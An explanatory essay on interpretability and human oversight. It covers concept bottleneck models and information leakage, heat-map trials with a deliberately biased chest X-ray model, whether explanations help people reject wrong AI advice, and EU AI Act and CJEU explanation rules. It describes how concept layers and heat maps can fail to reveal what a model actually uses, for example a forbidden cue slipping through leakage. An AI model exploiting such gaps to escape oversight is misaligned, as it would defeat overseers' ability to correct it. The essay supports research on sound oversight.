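CW-Net belongs to a family called concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of such a network, g, turns the input x into concept values, and another part, f, turns those values into the output:

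c = g(x), y = f(c)

Someone who disagrees with a concept value can overwrite it, and f then recomputes the output. Researchers call this a concept intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

Training rewards each unit for predicting its concept, but usually nothing stops the unit from also carrying other information. This is called leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case a unit could encode the entire input and still meet its training objective.

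For example, a hypothetical unit might represent "close to another vehicle". The car should stop when a vehicle blocks its lane, and f stops it if the unit's value exceeds 0.8.

| Scene | Vehicle close? | Unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty road | no | 0.1 | drive |
| car parked beside the lane | yes | 0.6 | drive |
| car stopped in the lane | yes | 0.95 | stop |

If the screen reports "yes" for values above 0.5, both the concept and the decision are correct in every scene. But the label doesn't include the other vehicle's position, which the decision depends on. If an overseer confirms the concept for the parked car by setting the unit to its true value of 1, the test car stops unnecessarily.

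*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concept values. If the three scenes are equally common, the best predictor given only "yes" or "no" would be right two times out of three, because it would have to guess between the parked car and the stopped one. The invented model is always right, so its leakage is 33 percentage points.

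Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compare how much a unit's value reveals about the final label, or about other concepts, with how much the true concept reveals. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these measures to four designs. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and a design that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, went to a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. So a low leakage score doesn't prove to an overseer that the model bases its decision on the concepts.

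### Random concepts that work as well as real ones

The models most similar to CW-Net are post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which also add a concept layer to a frozen network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built versions whose "concepts" were random weighted sums of the frozen activations. On a 100-class image benchmark, these were nearly as accurate as models of the same size with real concepts, and their accuracy rose as more random units were added.

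Two activations are enough to see why. Suppose the concept layer computes

c1 = 0.3·a1 + 0.8·a2

c2 = −0.5·a1 + 0.6·a2

and someone labels c1 "striped" and c2 "red". The next layer can recover the original activations exactly, since a1 = (0.6·c1 − 0.8·c2)/0.58 and a2 = (0.5·c1 + 0.3·c2)/0.58. It can then make the same decisions as the original network, whatever the labels are.

CW-Net has to pass on even less information. The original planner's last layer reduced each trajectory to one score, so a combination of concept units that carries roughly this number is enough to reproduce the planner's choices. The change of less than 1% in driving performance is therefore almost no evidence about the concepts. Driving barely changed even though the concepts were only 54% accurate, which suggests that much of the useful information passes through the units without matching their labels.

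Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested concept layers on artificial pictures of objects such as a red striped square, for which they knew every true concept. When they trained the layer on pictures that looked different from those in the task, its concept accuracy was 98% on the training pictures and 77% on the task pictures. The complete model still classified every task picture correctly. When they replaced the model's learned last layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, classification accuracy fell to 21%, because the learned last layer had been compensating for the faulty concepts.

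In another version, an object detector supplied the concept labels automatically. The model again scored 100%, but only 4% with the correct rule, barely above the 3% expected from guessing among 36 classes. Random labeling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training. Systematic errors, such as reporting a boat whenever the detector finds water, caused the damage.

The team deployed the test car on a private track, where a concept layer trained on recorded traffic may misidentify concepts because the surroundings are unusual. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking for such a change by training a simple classifier to distinguish activations from the training data from those recorded in the new place. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less one should trust the concepts. The check needs no concept labels from the new place.

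### When a correction makes things worse

If concept units mean what their labels say, replacing a wrong value with the true one should improve the decision on average. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this as a practical test of faithfulness. Making the correction is complicated even in the simplest models, because most units output numbers and a person supplies "yes" or "no". Almudévar and colleagues explain that the unit is usually set to the 95th or 5th percentile of its normal range, which erases any other information it carried. To address this, they add a training penalty that grows when a unit's value can't be predicted from its concept alone.

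Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied what happens when an overseer corrects only some of the concepts, as a busy person would. Suppose a car stops when the values of "close to another vehicle" and "approaching stopped vehicle" add up to at least 1. The true values are 1 and 0, but the network outputs 0 and 1. The two errors cancel, and the car rightly stops. If the driver notices only the second error and changes that value to 0, the sum falls to 0 and the car drives on. Correcting both values would make it stop.

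Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even for models that nearly satisfy two conditions Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed as signs of harmless leakage. In their experiments, the harm tended to be greater when the concept list left out information the task needs. They reduced the harm substantially by adding a training penalty for each correction that makes the prediction worse.

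Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't think leakage should be eliminated. A model can't recognise reptiles reliably if nobody included "scales" among its concepts, unless other information gets through. In an experiment on bird photographs using only 22 concepts, a strict model classified 47.6% of them correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units classified 73.3% correctly, and its concepts were about as accurate as the strict model's. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained it to predict well when all 22 concepts are set to their true values, and correcting concepts improved its predictions. On average, 4.3 of its five units with the largest weights for each species were also in the strict model's top five, almost the same overlap as between two strict models trained separately.

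This is good evidence that such a model uses its named concepts sensibly. It is less reassuring for an overseer who has to stop the model from using a forbidden cue, such as race in an X-ray. The 26 points of extra accuracy come from information outside the concept list, and a forbidden cue could enter the same way.

### Readable models instead of explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, draws a stricter conclusion in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the person relying on it doesn't know which 10% of decisions it gets wrong.

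Rudin also disputes that opaque models are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous offences, she finds that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. In her best-known example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again within two years. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that courts use. Rudin suggests that when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Readable models also came close to the neural network's accuracy on the pneumonia records.

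One objection is that raw images have no meaningful columns. A strict concept layer can supply some, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, as the fall from 73.3% to 47.6% shows. Rudin and her colleagues instead changed the design of the network. They built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. The evidence for a species might be that a wing in the new picture resembles one in a training picture. A person can judge the comparison by eye, but a network still determines what counts as similar. Kenny had used a related method before CW-Net, with individual driving scenes as the examples. Kenny and colleagues accept that reasoning over types of scene loses some of the benefits of specific examples, and suggest combining the two.

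CW-Net is only partly interpretable by Rudin's standard. Its last step is simple enough to inspect, but the frozen layers that feed the concept units are as opaque as before, and so is any neural network in the perception module. The human-written, rule-based safeguard saved the cyclist. Such rules are easier to read and check than a learned planner, but the team needed the planner for the car to drive like a person in ordinary traffic.

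Requiring readable concepts also gives power to whoever writes the list. Experts can choose and label the concepts, which is expensive, or developers can have a language model propose them. Either method can omit something the task depends on, and a company could leave out a concept that it would rather not display. An overseer also cannot use a concept layer to prove a rule about pedestrians if the layer has no unit for them. In the road tests, the driver learned that something was wrong because "close to cyclist" was on the list and its reading stayed near zero. If the team had left that concept out, the screen would have shown nothing unusual as the car stopped in front of the rider.

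## Clinicians checking a biased X-ray model

In the road tests, a single driver used a screen of concept readings to notice faults in a car's planner. A randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tested whether heat maps could similarly help several hundred clinicians notice when the model advising them followed an absurd rule. The trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, found that the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm done by the biased model.

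### The trial

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, who completed the trial as an online survey. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

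The first two cases came without AI, as a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for each disease, and the last came with advice from a fictional colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the ratings alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226 people).

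One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age and is not a sign of infection. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* mentions obesity as another basis for the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious, with the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

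| What the clinicians had | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| no AI | 73% | |
| standard model | about 76% | +2.9 points |
| standard model with heat maps | about 77% | +4.4 points |
| biased model | about 62% | −11.3 points |
| biased model with heat maps | about 64% | −9.1 points |

Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, so an 11.3-point drop in accuracy is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heat maps recovered 2.2 points, or one judgement for every five clinicians. Even if every judgement counted as independent, chance could produce a gap of about three points between groups of this size, so the trial can't exclude a small benefit, but it is good evidence against a large one. The heat maps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If they had helped clinicians recognise the bias, the gain should have been much larger with the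 biased model.

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. The biased models led them to diagnose diseases patients did not have.

The participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. Otherwise the test was an easy one for heat maps, because the team chose rules that would show up clearly in the wrong part of the image. The race signal in chest X-rays is spread over nearly the whole image, so a map of it would give a clinician much less to notice.

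### Why the heat maps did not warn them

Jabbour's own account, quoted by Malcom and Smith, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For the age rule, the clinician has to see that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bone looks different in old people, suspect that the model is estimating age, and conclude that its rating is no evidence of infection in this patient. Someone who stops at the first step can easily explain away the odd map, for example by assuming that heat maps are imprecise. That would often be reasonable, since some kinds of heat map hardly change when a network's weights are randomised.

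The students who looked at wolves and huskies did far better, and nearly all named the snow. But they had all studied machine learning and had seen the classifier make two mistakes. The researchers also asked them how they thought it told the animals apart, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. The clinicians also saw at most three cases from any one biased model, and a rule about age is hard to spot without comparing old patients with young ones.

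Some clinicians may not have known that a model could fail in this way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI system, and concludes that warnings reduced how much of the bias they adopted. The diseases, images and AI system were invented, so medical knowledge played no part. A warning might work less well on a doctor who already has a plausible diagnosis in mind, but it is easy to give and directly addresses one likely cause.

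Time pressure is another likely cause in hospitals, although an online survey can't reproduce it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance on AI to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. A busy doctor would probably study a heat map less carefully than the survey participants did.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

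An explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow good advice or by helping them notice bad advice. Only the second effect protects against a faulty model, and a single accuracy figure combines both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports them separately. When the AI system was right, explanations raised how often participants followed its advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

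Overall, these participants did better with explanations. Applying the same four percentages to better and worse systems shows how much this result depends on the system's quality.

| The system is right in | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| 50% of cases | 55.0% | 56.2% |
| 10% of cases | 43.0% | 41.4% |

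The small loss in the last row could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain where an overseer is needed most. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when given explanations, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

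Several studies of medical images found that explanations added little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a network that, like those of Rudin and her colleagues, compares new images with training images. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days with explanations too, again not a significant improvement over the estimates alone. Ten people are too few to detect a small effect, but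 individual clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.

Trust does not reliably follow correctness either. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, report that physicians reading chest X-rays trusted explanations of a single prediction more than explanations of the model in general, whether or not the advice was correct. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and half of them trusted false AI diagnoses that came with explanations. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without explanations.

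### Trials in which explanations helped

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 pictures. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone. It rose to 82.7% when the system also named the visual characteristics behind its prediction and marked where they were. This gain is statistically significant but equals less than half a picture per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They all saw the pictures first with the prediction alone and then again with explanations, so the second look may account for some of the gain. These accuracy figures combine cases where the classifier was right with cases where it was wrong,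 so they don't show whether the explanations helped dermatologists reject wrong advice.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a stronger positive result from a study by Senoner and coauthors. Experts who saw heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The second effect was missing in Jabbour's trial. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also cites a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, although such a score can rise through acceptance alone.

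Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asking 4,302 people online whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. The explanation listed the words that had most influenced the model's prediction, such as "normal" and "clear". Among sentences that a majority of people had misjudged without AI but the model had classified correctly, the majority got 76.4% right with the prediction alone and 88.9% with the explanation. The researchers report that explanations also helped people correct a first impression when the model was wrong. They collected the data in 2019 and used a support vector machine, a simpler classifier than a neural network.

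*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied fact-checking, where earlier work had found that fluent AI-written summaries could mislead people. Its explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none.

In most of these successful cases, people could check the explanation against something in front of them. A reader can see whether the word "clear" is in the sentence and whether it means what the model took it to mean, and a dermatologist can look for the named characteristic in the marked area. A highlighted rib gives a clinician no claim to check, because the map doesn't state what the model concluded from it. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the trials, though Senoner's heat maps are a partial exception to the pattern and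 no trial varied only whether the explanation could be checked. Checkable explanations can also mislead. *Show me the evidence* warns that evidence taken out of context could be highly persuasive.

### Noticing that a system has stopped working

A model can also work well when a hospital buys it and fail later. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure without explanations of the AI's recommendations. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system was 96% accurate, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

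The doctors' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, a common proposal for keeping people alert, but they scored 52.1% in the last block, against 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the recommendation.

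Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence fell before their trust did. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed, and a real system would rarely fail this fast. A slower or patchier decline would presumably be harder to notice.

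Seeing patients' outcomes may not correct a wrong belief either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave these patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw showed no difference. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment didn't work for anyone.

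Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better able to detect such faults because they can track results over many patients. A single doctor sees too few cases to tell a drop in accuracy from chance.

### What the EU AI Act expects of overseers

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover their accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Organisations that use these systems must also make sure their overseers are competent. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this duty has survived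 this year's changes to the law. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration has similarly called on developers to make a model's logic explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith.

Every clinician in Jabbour's trial could override the model, and half had the kind of interpretation tool that Article 14 mentions. The biased model still lowered the accuracy of those with the tool by 9.1 points. Overseers can therefore have everything on a list like Article 14's and still be unable to oversee a model effectively. The article asks providers to make oversight possible, and a provider could probably comply without measuring whether it works. A hospital could measure this by copying the trial, mixing a few cases from a deliberately faulty model into a training exercise and counting how many its staff overrule.

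Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to many high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most X-ray classifiers will be in the second group. Legal 500 adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. Some classifiers sold before August 2028 may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

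Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the listed uses, so it would help a person refused credit but usually not a patient misdiagnosed from an X-ray. It probably has little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, although Article 86 itself has not.

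### The refused phone contract

People refused credit already have a right to an explanation under EU data protection law. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, an administrative court in Vienna considered that the customer should receive at least the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

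The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The duty to explain falls on the data controller, the organisation responsible for processing the personal data. The customer's dispute over the scoring logic was with Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the assessment, not with the phone operator. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that people can understand which of their data it used, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises. The judgment holds that giving the person a complex formula is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggests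 that telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

The credit-scoring system in this case is not known to be a neural network. If a scoring company did use one, the formula would be its weights, and the ruling would not allow the company to send those to the customer. The company could follow the court's suggestion by running the network again with changed data, for example when a customer scores 0.46 and the phone operator requires 0.50 to approve a contract.

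| Change to the customer's data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.46 | refused |
| income 200 euros a month higher | 0.47 | refused |
| two more years at the same address | 0.51 | approved |
| no late payment on record | 0.55 | approved |

The customer learns that the late payment and the short time at the address mattered, and can challenge the decision if the late payment never happened. These answers are faithful because they come from the network itself. Attribution scores such as SHAP are a worse choice because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can't reliably show whether changing an input would raise or lower the output.

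The table covers only the changes the company tried, and the network may treat another customer's late payment quite differently. A customer who suspects that the network uses a forbidden cue, such as an address as a stand-in for ethnic origin, would need results for many customers to test this.

If a controller objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, MLex reports. A judge who received a neural network's weights could interpret them no better than the customer could, and would likewise need to have the network run on changed data.
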